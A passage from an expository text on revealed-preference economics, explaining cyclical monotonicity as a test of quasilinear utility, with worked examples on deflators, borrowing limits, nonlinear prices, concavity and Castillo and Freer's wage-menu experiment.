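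Jean-Charles Rochet extended the theorem to quasilinear preferences of any shape in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). He recalls in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024) that Rockafellar, who was visiting Paris at the time, encouraged him to do so. Rochet wanted to know which decisions an organiser can support with payments, a problem we discuss below.

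*The Strong Law of Demand* (Brown and Calsamiglia, 2003) brought the condition to consumer theory. It showed that a demand function comes from maximising quasilinear utility within a budget if and only if the function is cyclically monotone. It also gave the equivalent result for finite records of purchases, on which Brown and Calsamiglia based their 2007 article on welfare measurement.

### When it is enough to check pairs

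With only one good, any record that obeys the law of demand also satisfies cyclical monotonicity. A record fails cyclical monotonicity if some reordering of the quantities would have cost less. Suppose the consumer never buys more at a higher price. If a reordering places a larger quantity at a higher price and a smaller quantity at a lower one, swapping the two reduces the total cost. We can keep making such swaps until the largest quantity is at the lowest price and the smallest is at the highest, which is how the consumer actually bought them, so no reordering could have cost less.

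With two goods, there may be no single order of purchases from cheap to expensive. In the shopper's record, tea was most expensive at purchase 2 and coffee at purchase 3. Rochet's 1987 paper shows that with several goods, the condition requires symmetric cross-price effects as well as monotonicity.

The consumer from the previous section buys 10 − 2p_1 + p_2 pounds of tea and 8 − 2p_2 pounds of coffee. Their demand lacks this symmetry, yet any two of their purchases obey the law of demand. If we observe the consumer at the four pairs of prices (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1), no cycle has a negative sum, so they also pass the full test. But if we observe them at twenty pairs of prices, evenly spaced around the square with those corners, they fail, because the cycle that passes through all twenty and visits the corners in that order sums to −0.2. A short record may contain too few prices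 to reveal the asymmetry.

Checking pairs of purchases can be enough even with several goods. Rochet cites a theorem that Saks and Yu proved in 2005. Applied to purchases, it covers a consumer who chooses from a finite list of bundles and whose choice we observe at every price in a region that contains all averages of its prices. If every pair of these choices obeys the law of demand, so does every longer cycle. So if the shopper only ever bought one of their three bundles, and we could see what they would buy at all the prices in between, some pair of purchases would violate the law of demand. We need to check longer cycles partly because real records have gaps.

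### How the test differs from Afriat's

Afriat's inequalities for ordinary utility are the inequalities above with each cost difference p^t·(x^s − x^t) multiplied by a positive number λ^t. Quasilinear utility requires a solution in which every λ^t is 1 (Brown and Calsamiglia 2014, *Alfred Marshall's cardinal theory of value*).

λ^t scales the length of every arrow that starts at purchase t but can't change its sign, so GARP depends only on the signs of the lengths. If some arrows in a cycle are negative and none is positive, the sum is negative whatever the λ's are, and GARP fails. Such a record also fails cyclical monotonicity, so every record that passes the quasilinear test satisfies GARP. If a cycle has a positive arrow, we can choose λ's that make it outweigh the negative ones. Afriat's theorem guarantees that when GARP holds, a single set of λ's works for all cycles at once.

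For the shopper's original record, the λ's must satisfy

2λ^1 − 8λ^2 + 5λ^3 ≥ 0.

This fails if all three λs are equal, but holds if λ^1 and λ^3 are 1 and λ^2 is at most 0.875. So the shopper could have made these purchases if an extra shilling was worth at least an eighth less to them at purchase 2 than at the other two.

Sákovics suggests allowing λ to vary by up to 20%, because a consumer could borrow on a credit card for a year at about that rate of interest. The shopper's purchases meet this standard, but those in Sákovics's own example of goods A and B don't, since they require λ to at least double. He argues that empirical researchers should use cyclical monotonicity instead of GARP, since both sets of purchases satisfy GARP.

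### Incomes don't matter, but inflation does

Like estimates of quasilinear demand, the test needs no income data. *Revealed Price Preference* describes a common alternative, which is to add a good that represents everything else the consumer buys and then test GARP on the larger set of goods. That requires a price for the added good and data on total spending.

The test also works for groups. If several consumers face the same prices, the sum around a cycle for their total purchases equals the total of their individual sums. So if each consumer satisfies cyclical monotonicity, the group does too, as Brown and Calsamiglia point out. An extra shilling may be worth more to some consumers than to others, as long as its value to each person stays constant. If the group fails, at least one member must have failed, but a group can pass even when some members fail, because one person's positive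 sum can cancel another's negative one. A group can violate GARP, by contrast, even when every member satisfies it.

However, the quasilinear test is sensitive to inflation in a way that GARP isn't. GARP only compares what different bundles cost at the same date, so multiplying all of one date's prices by the same number makes no difference. Cyclical monotonicity adds sums of money from different dates, so a shilling has to buy the same amount of other things at each date.

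To correct for inflation, let d^t be the price of other things at purchase t. Leftover money then buys (I^t − p^t·x)/d^t units of them, where I^t is income. The consumer maximises

u(x) + (I^t − p^t·x)/d^t,

and since income is again a separate term, the best bundle maximises u(x) − (p^t/d^t)·x. We should therefore divide each date's prices by d^t, which economists call a deflator, before running the test.

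The choice of deflator can change the result. Suppose other things cost the same at purchases 1 and 3 but more at purchase 2. If one price index puts the increase at 10%, the sum around the shopper's cycle is 2 − 8/1.1 + 5, or about −0.27, and the record fails. If another puts it at 20%, the sum is about 0.33, and the record passes.

Deflating can also turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the price of tea rises from 1 shilling to 1.1 and a consumer cuts their purchases from three pounds to two. Before deflating, the data pass because the consumer buys less when the price rises. If other prices rose by 20% over the same period, the deflated data fail, because tea became about 8% cheaper relative to everything else and the consumer bought less of it. Both sets of data satisfy GARP because there is only one good.

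Dividing a date's prices by d^t has the same effect on the inequalities as setting λ^t to 1/d^t. Afriat's theorem therefore implies that a researcher who could choose any deflators could make every record that satisfies GARP pass the quasilinear test. The test is stricter than GARP only if the deflators come from an independent source, such as a published price index.

Even a good index may be wrong for a particular consumer. The deflation is exact if the prices of all other goods rise and fall together. A later version of *Revealed Price Preference* calls the assumptions that justify deflating fairly standard but strong. If other prices move separately, the correct deflator depends on what else the consumer buys. When rents rise and train fares fall, a tenant who walks to work needs a different deflator from a homeowner who commutes by train. These differences matter less for a few months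 of grocery shopping than for a household survey that covers decades.

### Records that pass too easily

Suppose someone buys one pound of tea at 1 shilling a pound and later buys three pounds at the same price. The sum around the cycle is 1×(3 − 1) + 1×(1 − 3) = 0, so the purchases are consistent with quasilinear utility. In the constructed utility function, three pounds are worth exactly 2 shillings more than one pound, so at this price the consumer is indifferent between them.

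If the consumer had a pay rise and spent some of it on tea, the test can't detect this income effect unless prices also change. When prices never change, the sum around every cycle is exactly zero, so a consumer passes whatever bundles they buy.

A third purchase, at a price slightly below 1 shilling, can reveal the problem. Suppose the consumer also buys two pounds at 0.9. This is consistent with buying one pound at 1 shilling, since they bought more at the lower price. But someone who was willing to buy three pounds at 1 shilling should buy at least three at 0.9. The sum for those two purchases is 1×(2 − 3) + 0.9×(3 − 2) = −0.1, so the record fails the test, and no consumer with quasilinear utility could have made all three purchases.

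We could instead rule out ties by assuming that u is strictly concave, meaning that the average of two different bundles is always worth more than the average of their values. Then only one bundle can be best at any given prices, and the sum around a cycle of different bundles must be greater than zero. The purchases of one and three pounds at the same price violate this condition. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a similarly strengthened version of GARP for consumers with ordinary utility who always have a single best bundle.

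This assumption isn't always reasonable. Marshall's tea drinker, who buys whole pounds, values the third pound at exactly 10 shillings. At a price of 10 shillings, he is equally happy with two pounds or three, so we shouldn't call him inconsistent if he buys two pounds one year and three the next.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the consumer values leftover money. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to spend on tea and coffee over a year, and divides it between shopping trips to maximize u(x^1) + u(x^2) + … . If buying the same bundles in a different order would have cost less, they could have spent the savings on more tea and coffee and raised the total. So their purchases must satisfy cyclical monotonicity too. Lanier and colleagues credit Martin Browning with proving in 1989 that this kind of behaviour implies nothing more than cyclical monotonicity. Purchases alone therefore can't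 tell us whether a consumer is weighing tea against money or against tea later.

### The same condition for payments

In the consumer's problem, we know the prices and look for the values. Rochet's 1987 theorem covers the reverse problem, in which an organiser decides who gets what based on the values people report and looks for payments that make honest reporting worthwhile.

Suppose a theatre gives tickets to people who say a ticket is worth 5 pounds to them, but not to people who say it is worth 10. Let q be how much more someone pays with a ticket than without one. People with a value of 5 will tell the truth only if q is at most 5. People with a value of 10 will pretend to have a value of 5 unless q is at least 10. No payments satisfy both requirements, so the theatre can't get both groups to tell the truth under this rule.

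In general, let b_i(y) be the value of a bundle y to a person of type i. The organiser gives y_i to people who report type i and charges them q_i. Honesty is worthwhile if, for all types i and j,

b_i(y_i) − q_i ≥ b_i(y_j) − q_j.

If we add these inequalities around a cycle of types, the payments cancel, just as u did for the consumer. The remaining condition is that giving each type's bundle to the next type in the cycle must not increase the total value. Rochet proved that suitable payments exist if and only if this holds for every cycle. We can find them with the shortest-route method, using differences in value as the lengths of the arrows. If people differ only in how much they would pay for more of a single good, and the same people would pay more at every quantity, the condition is that people with higher values never get less.

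## What does negative leftover money mean?

The derivation of cyclical monotonicity assumed that the consumer could have paid for any bundle in the record, if necessary by borrowing. To see where this assumption comes in, let μ^t(x) be the money left after buying x on the t-th budget. With fixed prices and an income of I^t,

μ^t(x) = I^t − p^t·x.

If x^t was the best choice at purchase t, then for every other bundle x^s in the record

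u(x^t) + μ^t(x^t) ≥ u(x^s) + μ^t(x^s).

The test uses this inequality for every pair of purchases, so it requires a value of μ^t for bundles that the consumer bought at other times, perhaps when they had more money or prices were lower. To say that u rationalises the record, we need a value of μ^t for every possible bundle, because x^t has to be at least as good as all of them. A large enough bundle costs more than any given income, so μ^t(x) must be negative for some x.

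The test doesn't show when this happens. It uses only the difference μ^t(x^t) − μ^t(x^s), which equals p^t·(x^s − x^t), so income cancels whether or not the consumer could afford x^s. We can do without income data only because we assume the consumer never lacked the money for a bundle they would have preferred.

Castillo and Freer allow leftover money to be negative because this simplifies the analysis, and they interpret negative money as borrowing. On this interpretation, a budget that extends below zero means that no liquidity limit binds. A liquidity limit is a cap on what someone can spend now, whatever they will earn later, and it binds if they would spend more without it. It need not bind a consumer who never borrows. For example, someone with 10 shillings who wants only 2 shillings' worth of sugar would buy the same amount with unlimited credit.

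The shopper whose three purchases of tea and coffee failed the test spent 6 shillings the first time, when the second bundle would have cost 8, and 3 shillings the third time, when the first bundle would have cost 8. The failure is evidence against quasilinear tastes only if the shopper could have spent 8 shillings both times.

Castillo and Freer's own experiment avoids the problem. They offered students menus of paid data-entry work. Every menu listed a positive payment for each number of tasks from one to ten, so the students could have chosen any option in the comparisons without going into debt. Shopping records rarely show that buyers could have done the same.

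### When the consumer can't borrow

Suppose the consumer in the earlier example, who values x pounds of sugar at 2√x shillings, cannot borrow and shops once just before payday and once just after.

| | Income | Price | Pounds wanted | Pounds bought | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before payday | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| After payday | 10 | 2/3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |

The consumer buys more sugar at the higher price, which violates the law of demand. The purchase record therefore fails the test for quasilinear utility, even though the consumer's tastes are quasilinear and never changed.

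The error is in the comparison before payday. At that price, 2.25 pounds would have cost 1.125 shillings, leaving −0.125 shillings. The test counts this as an option the consumer turned down, which would imply that the extra quarter-pound is worth at most 0.125 shillings to them. It is actually worth about 0.17 shillings, so they would have borrowed the missing 0.125 to buy it if they could.

We can repair the test by keeping the inequality for purchases t and s only if the consumer could have paid for x^s at t, so that p^t·x^s ≤ I^t. If we add up the remaining inequalities around a cycle, the values of u cancel as before. The repaired condition is that

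Σ p^k·(x^(k+1) − x^k) ≥ 0

around every cycle in which the consumer could have afforded each next bundle x^(k+1) at purchase k. In the example, they could afford two pounds after payday but not 2.25 pounds before it, so no such cycle exists and the record passes.

The condition is also sufficient. Draw only the arrows that lead to affordable bundles, and let u^s be the length of the shortest route that ends at s, starting from any purchase. (A route with no arrows has length zero.) These numbers satisfy all the inequalities we kept. For any other bundle, let

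u(x) = the smallest of u^t + p^t·(x − x^t) over the purchases t at which x was affordable.

Each x^t is then the best bundle the consumer could afford. But this formula doesn't guarantee that u is continuous or increasing. It assigns no value to bundles that were never affordable, and u can jump at the edge of a budget, where one of the expressions drops out. To avoid these problems, we can keep every expression and add a penalty for going over budget, equal to K times the amount by which p^t·x exceeds I^t. If K is large enough, the purchased bundles keep their values and u is continuous and increasing.

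We still can't guarantee that u is concave. Suppose someone with 3 shillings buys two pounds of sugar at 1 shilling a pound, and later, with 10 shillings, buys four pounds at 2 shillings a pound. This record passes the repaired test, which drops the first comparison because the consumer couldn't then afford four pounds. But they stopped at two pounds with a shilling left, so the third pound was worth at most 1 shilling to them. If u were concave, each pound would be worth no more than the one before, so the third and fourth together would be worth at most 2 shillings. The consumer later paid 4 shillings for those two pounds, so they must have had an unusual use for exactly four pounds.

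Assuming that u is concave has testable implications when the consumer can't borrow, although it added none when they could borrow freely. If u is concave and the consumer has money left over, they wouldn't gain by borrowing to buy a bundle they can't otherwise afford. If they would, they would also have gained by moving a small, affordable step towards that bundle. A researcher who assumes concavity can therefore keep every comparison from purchases that left some money unspent.

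The repair requires data on how much the consumer could have spent, and it weakens the test. At worst, the test reduces to GARP. If we know only what the consumer spent, that may have been all they had, so we can keep only comparisons with bundles that cost no more than x^t. Every arrow then has a length of zero or less. The sum around a cycle is at least zero only if every arrow in it has length zero, which is what GARP requires.

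### Borrowing at a price

Most people can borrow, but at a higher rate than they earn on savings. *Tractable consumer choice* (Friedman and Sákovics, 2015) shows that λ then takes two values. If the interest rate is q on savings and r on loans, a shilling spent out of savings costs the consumer 1 + q shillings later, and a borrowed shilling costs 1 + r. So λ is higher by a factor of (1 + r)/(1 + q) when the consumer spends more than the cash they have.

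Suppose the sugar buyer earns nothing on savings and pays 20% interest on loans. At a price of 0.5 shillings a pound, they want four pounds if they can pay the 2 shillings in cash. On credit, sugar effectively costs 0.6 shillings a pound, so they want only 1/0.6², or about 2.78 pounds, which costs 1.39 shillings before interest. A buyer with less than 1.39 shillings borrows the difference and buys 2.78 pounds, while one with more than 2 shillings buys four. Extra cash changes the purchase only between those amounts, where the buyer spends all of it on sugar.

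This range is narrower when credit is cheaper. Friedman and Sákovics suppose that the gap between the two rates is about 2% a month for a typical consumer with a credit card. A price cut of about 2% would then be enough to make someone spending exactly their available cash start to borrow. At the other extreme, a consumer who lives from one payday to the next can't borrow at any rate. The textbook consumer, who spends all of a fixed budget on a few goods, is more extreme still, since they can't even keep unspent money.

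### Why λ might stay constant

Even with free borrowing, a debt today means less money to spend later, and this could raise λ. To see by how much, let L be everything the consumer can spend over the rest of their life, and V(L) the most utility they can get from it. Friedman and Sákovics assume that what the consumer buys today doesn't affect how much they will enjoy other things later, apart from using up money. The consumer then maximises

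u(x) + V(L − p·x).

λ is the slope of V, or the value of a little more future spending. If p·x is small compared with L, V is close to a straight line over the relevant range, and the consumer chooses almost as if maximising u(x) − λp·x.

On this account, leftover money is a contribution to all future spending, and a negative amount reduces that spending in the same way that a positive amount adds to it. Nothing special happens at zero, where the consumer has spent exactly this month's income.

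Friedman and Sákovics give the example of a man with a lifetime income of $1 million who is deciding whether to buy a $100 bottle of champagne. His V is proportional to the logarithm of wealth, so buying the bottle raises his λ by about 0.01%. By the same formula, a $20,000 car would raise it by about 2%, and a $200,000 deposit on a house would raise it by 25%. For expensive items such as cars, Friedman and Sákovics recommend using a different λ for each price range.

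The same reasoning applies to income. An unexpected $100 hardly changes λ, but a permanent 10% rise in lifetime income would lower this man's λ by about 9%, and he would buy more. So rich people can buy more champagne than poor people even if each person's λ is constant. A constant λ requires only that a consumer's lifetime prospects stay about the same while we observe their purchases.

This is close to the permanent income hypothesis, the idea that people base their spending on their long-run income rather than on this month's earnings. Bewley (1977), in *The permanent income hypothesis*, built a theory of the consumer's lifetime problem on a constant marginal utility of money. Someone who receives a windfall of 120 shillings and spreads it over ten years of monthly shopping spends only 1 shilling more each month. In a bad month, they can draw on savings instead of cutting back, so savings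 can take the place of credit as long as they don't run out.

The argument works best for patient people, who care about the distant future and so can spread a gain or loss over many dates. *Welfare measurements with heterogeneous agents* (Dec and Weretka, 2021) proves a related result: if consumers are patient, their equivalent and compensating variations for different policies nearly add up. Under quasilinear utility they add up exactly.

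Sákovics gives a second reason to expect a stable λ. People don't solve a lifetime plan before each purchase, but treat λ as a rule of thumb and revise it only from time to time. In the version he developed with Friedman, the consumer periodically adjusts λ to the prices they have seen, weighting each good by its share of their spending. Suppose a good that takes 5% of spending becomes 25% more expensive, and the consumer expects the rise to last. At the usual quantity, an extra shilling spent on the good now buys 20% less utility than before, so λ falls by 5% of that 20%, or 1%.

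### One budget for many dates

Browning (1989), in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, considered a consumer with perfect foresight who can borrow and save freely. This consumer has one total budget W for all dates and chooses bundles to maximise

u(x^1) + u(x^2) + … subject to p^1·x^1 + p^2·x^2 + … ≤ W.

This problem has no leftover money, but it is consistent with exactly the same purchase records as quasilinear utility.

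One direction takes a single step. If each x^t maximises u(x) − p^t·x, then for any other plan y^1, y^2, … we can add up the inequalities for all dates to get

Σ u(x^t) − Σ u(y^t) ≥ Σ p^t·x^t − Σ p^t·y^t.

If the other plan costs no more than the actual one, the right side is at least zero, so the other plan can't have higher total utility. Conversely, if someone maximises total utility under one budget, we already know that their purchases satisfy cyclical monotonicity, so some quasilinear utility function rationalises them.

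Lanier and colleagues point out that the function may not be the same one. Let u(x) = 2√x at two dates, with sugar costing 1 shilling a pound at the first and 0.5 at the second. A consumer with 3 shillings to spend across both dates buys one pound and then four, as a quasilinear consumer with the same u would. With 12 shillings, they buy four pounds and then sixteen. These purchases also pass the test, but the quasilinear function that fits them is 4√x. The richer and poorer consumers enjoy sugar equally, but a shilling is worth half as much to the richer one, so the same sugar is worth twice as many shillings to them.

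A record can therefore pass even when income affects what the consumer buys. This consumer buys four times as much of everything when their total budget is four times as large. The record passes because the same budget covers all its dates. A record that mixed purchases from the first consumer and the second could fail.

With interest, the consumer has to compare prices at different dates in present value. Deaton (1986), in *Life-Cycle Models of Consumption*, explains how to do this in Browning's test by discounting each price back to the first date. At 5% interest, a shilling due in a year costs about 0.95 shillings today. If sugar costs 1 shilling both now and next year, it is cheaper next year in present value, and the consumer should buy at least as much of it then as now.

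### Should the test replace GARP?

Sákovics bases his case for replacing GARP with cyclical monotonicity on his example of the consumer who switched from B to A when the price of B fell from 3 to 2 and A still cost 1. These choices satisfy GARP because the consumer's second budget may have been too small for B. Sákovics objects that the theory behind GARP doesn't explain where the budget comes from, so the budget could be almost anything. He would rather drop it and ask how much λ would have had to change to explain the switch, because we have reasons to expect λ to be stable.

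We saw that λ must have at least doubled between the two choices. More generally, if B costs p on the second occasion, the choices are consistent only if

λ^2(p − 1) ≥ 2λ^1.

If λ is constant, p must be at least 3.

With his 20% allowance for the cost of credit, Sákovics would accept the second choice if p is at least 2.6. This assumes λ^1 is 20% below λ^2, so p − 1 must be at least 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If λ^2 is instead 20% above λ^1, which fits the explanation based on interest better, the threshold is 1 + 2/1.2, or about 2.67. With the 2% monthly gap between borrowing and saving rates, the threshold would be about 2.96.

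Whether we should call this consumer irrational depends on their finances. If they have a bank account and are choosing between two cheap goods, it is hard to believe that λ doubled in a few weeks, and Sákovics's verdict is sensible. If they have 1.50 left until payday and no credit, A was the only possible choice. If we knew the consumer had at least 2 to spend on the second occasion, we could use the repaired test to reject quasilinear utility without assuming anything about credit. The choices would still satisfy GARP, because it uses only what the consumer spent.

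Sákovics's proposal is therefore reasonable for small purchases over a short period by people with savings or credit. It is less convincing as a general standard of rationality, since a rational person can fail the test just because they are short of cash.

### When λ does move

Sákovics makes an exception for large shocks to lifetime wealth. If V is logarithmic, λ is inversely proportional to remaining wealth, so losing half of that wealth doubles λ. That would be enough to explain the choices in his example. A serious illness or the loss of a career could halve someone's remaining wealth, but a bad week at work could not.

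Credit limits can affect λ before they bind. Wang, Wang and Yang (2013), in *Optimal Consumption and Savings with Stochastic Income and Recursive Utility*, model a consumer with uncertain earnings who faces borrowing constraints. An extra dollar of wealth is worth more than a dollar to this consumer, partly because it protects them if their income falls. Its value declines as their wealth rises relative to their earnings. The repaired test removes bundles that the consumer couldn't afford today, but it doesn't correct for the fact that someone who could afford more sugar may hold back because they might need the money next month.

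Evidence from the United States suggests that many households are in this position or spend what they earn. Campbell and Mankiw (1990), in *Permanent Income, Current Income, and Consumption*, estimated from postwar national data that about half of all income goes to people who consume their current income rather than their permanent income. *The Sensitivity of Consumption to Transitory Income* (1980) followed the food spending of about 2,000 households. Food spending responded much more strongly to permanent changes in income than to temporary ones, but the response to temporary changes was clearly positive. Under a constant λ, that response would be almost zero.

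Slow adjustment to inflation can also make λ appear to move. Suppose all prices and incomes double. A shilling now buys half as much, so λ should halve, but Friedman and Sákovics expect people to take some time to notice. A sugar buyer who keeps using λ = 1 when the price goes from 0.5 to 1 cuts their purchases from four pounds to one. Corrected for inflation, the price is still 0.5. If the same person had bought 3.3 pounds at 0.55 before the inflation, the corrected record would show them buying less at a lower price, which violates the law of demand.

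λ is more likely to change over long periods. Browning rejected a constant marginal utility of discounted spending using postwar national data from each of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, but did not reject it for long sub-periods. Deaton tested a simple implication of the theory on United States data from 1954 to 1984. Total consumption should rise when the real after-tax interest rate is positive, because later consumption is then cheaper in present value, and fall when the rate is negative. This prediction held in only 15 of the 31 years. Consumption rose in every year but one, including most of the 1970s, when real interest rates were negative. Allowing for impatience doesn't help, since impatient people would want to consume even more now and less later.

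Deaton also considered whether changes in working hours could explain the pattern, since people may want to buy more when they work more. In years when real interest rates were negative and discounted wages were rising, any rise in consumption should have come with a rise in hours. Consumption rose in 16 such years, but hours fell in five of them.

He mainly blamed the practice of treating the whole country as one person. We saw that a group satisfies cyclical monotonicity if each of its members does, but this assumes that the same people are present at every date. In a real population, old people die and young people replace them. Deaton describes an economy in which everyone's consumption rises steadily throughout their life, as the theory predicts for a positive interest rate. Yet total consumption never grows, because those who die were consuming more than the young people who replace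 them.

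## Does the test work with nonlinear prices and indivisible goods?

So far each good has had a fixed price per unit, but many prices depend on how much someone buys. Shops offer discounts on large quantities, some water companies charge heavy users more per unit, and income tax often takes a larger share of high earnings. The leftover-money function μ^t(x) can describe all of these. For a worker deciding how much to work, x is leisure and μ^t(x) is take-home pay.

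Castillo and Freer show that the test carries over. If x^t was the best choice on the t-th budget, then for any other bundle x^s

u(x^s) − u(x^t) ≤ μ^t(x^t) − μ^t(x^s).

The right side is the extra cost of buying x^s instead of x^t. When we add up these inequalities around a cycle, the values of u cancel as before, which leaves

Σ [μ^k(x^k) − μ^k(x^(k+1))] ≥ 0.

With fixed prices, each term equals p^k·(x^(k+1) − x^k), so this is the condition we already had. If a record satisfies it, we can again find values u^t by the shortest-route method, using the extra costs as the lengths of the arrows. For other bundles, let

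u(x) = the smallest of u^t + μ^t(x^t) − μ^t(x) over all purchases t.

This function rationalises the record. It is continuous and increasing as long as every μ^t is continuous and falls when the consumer buys more.

Suppose a grocer charges 1 shilling a pound for the first three pounds of sugar and 0.5 for each further pound, and a consumer buys two pounds. Later the grocer charges 0.8 for every pound, and the consumer buys five. A researcher who knew only the prices on the receipts would see someone buying more sugar at 0.8 than at 1, as the law of demand requires. But under the first price list, three more pounds would have cost 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 shillings, and the consumer turned them down. Later they paid 2.4 shillings for those three extra pounds. The sum around the cycle is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the record fails the test. To run the test we need the whole price list, including prices for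 quantities the consumer didn't buy.

### When concavity matters

With fixed prices, the constructed u is the minimum of several straight-line expressions, so assuming concavity added nothing we could test. With nonlinear prices, each expression has the same shape as the cost of the goods. Under quantity discounts, cost rises more and more slowly, so the expressions and their minimum are concave. Assuming concavity therefore still adds nothing testable, as Dziewulski and colleagues note for ordinary utility. It does add a testable restriction when each extra unit costs more than the last.

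Suppose a household has 20 shillings to spend on each of two days. On the first day, water costs 1 shilling a barrel for the first three barrels and 5 shillings for each additional barrel, and the household buys two. On the second day, every barrel costs 2 shillings, and the household buys four. The third and fourth barrels together would have cost 6 shillings on the first day and cost 4 on the second. The sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so the record passes.

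But no concave u fits these choices. The household could have had a third barrel for 1 shilling on the first day, so that barrel is worth at most 1 shilling to them. They paid 4 shillings for the third and fourth together, so the fourth must be worth at least 3. This would make sense if they need two barrels for cooking and another two to fill a bath, since half a bath is of little use.

To test for a concave u, Castillo and Freer replace each budget with its tangent at the chosen point, as if the price of a little more at x^t applied to every quantity. They then run the ordinary test. On the first day the tangent price is 1 shilling a barrel, so the third and fourth barrels would together cost 2 shillings. The sum becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the record fails the test.

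If u is concave and x^t is the best choice on the real budget, then x^t is also the best choice at the tangent prices. Otherwise some bundle x would be better at those prices, and, because u is concave, so would a small step from x^t towards x. For a small enough step, the tangent prices are almost exactly the real ones, so the consumer could have done better than x^t on the real budget. The converse requires that extra units never get cheaper. The real budget then contains nothing that the tangent doesn't, so a bundle that is best on the tangent is also best on the real budget. With quantity discounts the converse can fail. The tangent price for the sugar buyer's first purchase is 1 shilling a pound, and the record passes at that price but fails on the real price list.

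The household's choices show that concavity and quasilinearity can't both hold, but we can explain them by giving up either one. The bath explains them without concavity. We can also keep concavity and give up quasilinearity. Four barrels would have cost 8 shillings on either day, so on the first day the household could have had exactly what it chose on the second, and it chose something else. If it was better off on the first day, and buys less water when it is better off, then it could value another barrel at only 1 shilling on the first day and 2 on the second.

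Convexity is the counterpart of concavity for preferences that need not be quasilinear. It means that a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse of the two, and quasilinear preferences satisfy it exactly when u is concave. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) shows that convexity adds no restrictions beyond GARP if any mixture of two unaffordable options is also unaffordable, and any mixture of two options on or beyond the edge of the budget is also on or beyond the edge. Fixed prices and quantity discounts satisfy this condition. Rising prices generally don't, because the budget then bulges outwards and can contain a mixture of two options that lie outside it.

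One of their examples shows how convexity can then fail. A consumer chooses a from one budget and b from another, and neither option was affordable on the other's budget, so the two choices satisfy GARP. But one mixture of a and b lies inside the first budget and another lies inside the second, so the consumer strictly prefers a to the first mixture and b to the second. At least one of these mixtures must then be worse than both a and b, which convexity forbids. Quah and Tang's general test applies the same reasoning to larger groups of chosen bundles, checking whether some member of each group could be the worst. It needs at most as many rounds as there are chosen bundles.

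### An experiment with wage schedules

Castillo and Freer tested these assumptions in the data-entry experiment mentioned earlier, which they ran in 2021 with 65 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. The students copied tables from the 1876 Peruvian census into a grid, and software checked the totals. After a practice table, each student saw 20 menus and chose one of ten contracts from each. The pay ranged from about $3 for one task to about $27 for ten. A computer then picked one menu at random, and the student did the work they had chosen. Students earned $15 on average.

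One menu paid $5.39 for one task, $9.81 for two and so on up to $22.42 for ten. The second task added $4.42 and the tenth only $0.59, so concavity has testable consequences here. A student with quasilinear preferences cares only about how much each extra task adds to the pay. If we raised the pay for all ten contracts by $2, they would choose the same one.

Only the 11 students who chose the same number of tasks from every menu passed any of the tests exactly. Such a student can't fail, because every term in the sum is zero. The other 54 didn't even satisfy GARP.

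Castillo and Freer allowed for mistakes by using the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that is consistent with a theory. If we must discard 5 of a student's 20 choices before the rest pass, the index is 0.75.

Even someone who chose at random would be consistent some of the time, so the index needs a cut-off. To set it, Castillo and Freer simulated 400,000 students who picked contracts at random, with the same frequencies as the real students in each menu. They set the cut-off for general utility at 0.70, or 14 of the 20 choices, so that about 5% of the simulated students would pass. Quasilinear utility is a special case of general utility, so for that test they compared the real students only with simulated ones who had passed the general test. They treated concavity in the same way.

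| Utility function | Students who passed at the 5% level | Cut-off | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50 of 65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Quasilinear | 43 of those 50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Concave | 41 of those 50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Quasilinear and concave | 24 of the 43 who passed as quasilinear | 0.70 | 0.63 |

As with the household buying water, either assumption seems reasonable alone, but the two together fit far fewer people. Castillo and Freer conclude that tests that require concavity greatly understate the support for quasilinear utility. This matters for tax research because economists often assume both when estimating how working hours respond to a tax schedule.

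### How much the experiment shows

The quasilinear test allows for a lot of error, since a student could pass after we discarded 7 of their 20 choices. Passing means that they were more consistent than someone choosing at random, not that their preferences are quasilinear. A student with a modest income effect could easily pass.

The 11 students who never varied their choice also count as passes for every theory, although we can learn little from their choices about how they trade effort for money. They may have had a strong preference for a certain number of tasks, or they may not have read the menus closely. Without them, 39 of 54 students pass the general test, 32 of those 39 pass the quasilinear test, and only 13 of those 32 pass when we add concavity.

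The share of students excluded by adding concavity depends on the method. At the stricter 1% level, 26 of 33 students pass the quasilinear test and 19 of those 26 also pass with concavity, so concavity excludes 27% of them instead of 44%. Castillo and Freer also tried an index that measures mistakes in money instead of counting them. With this index, at the 5% level, 47 of 49 students pass the quasilinear test and 34 of those 47 also pass with concavity. Both indices strongly support quasilinear utility, but the evidence against concavity is weaker under the money index.

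The tangent test may also be too strict for these menus. A list of ten contracts has no slope at the chosen point, so Castillo and Freer used the pay for the next task as the slope, which they acknowledge is an approximation. Suppose a student needs at least $1.50 to do a third task, $2 to do a fourth and more for each later one. In the menu above, the fourth task adds $2.44 and the fifth adds $1.72, so the student chooses four. If the fourth task adds only $1.90 in another menu, the student chooses three. These preferences are quasilinear and concave, but the tangent test treats the student as doing four tasks at a wage of $1.72 and only three at a higher wage of $1.90, which is a violation. Some of the 19 students who passed the test for quasilinearity but failed when concavity was also required may have failed for this reason.

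The stakes were also small. For someone with the $1 million lifetime income of the champagne buyer, earning $27 would lower λ by less than 0.003%. Any student who thought of the pay as part of their lifetime income should therefore have behaved almost exactly as quasilinear utility predicts. So the experiment could reveal income effects only in students who considered the pay in isolation, perhaps because they wanted to earn a particular sum that day. Castillo and Freer note that studies of lottery wins and large subsidies do find income effects, and suggest that quasilinear utility may be reasonable only for small changes in income.

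### Goods that come in whole units

The derivation of cyclical monotonicity does not require divisible goods. It works for Marshall's tea drinker, who buys whole pounds, as well as for someone who buys sugar by weight.

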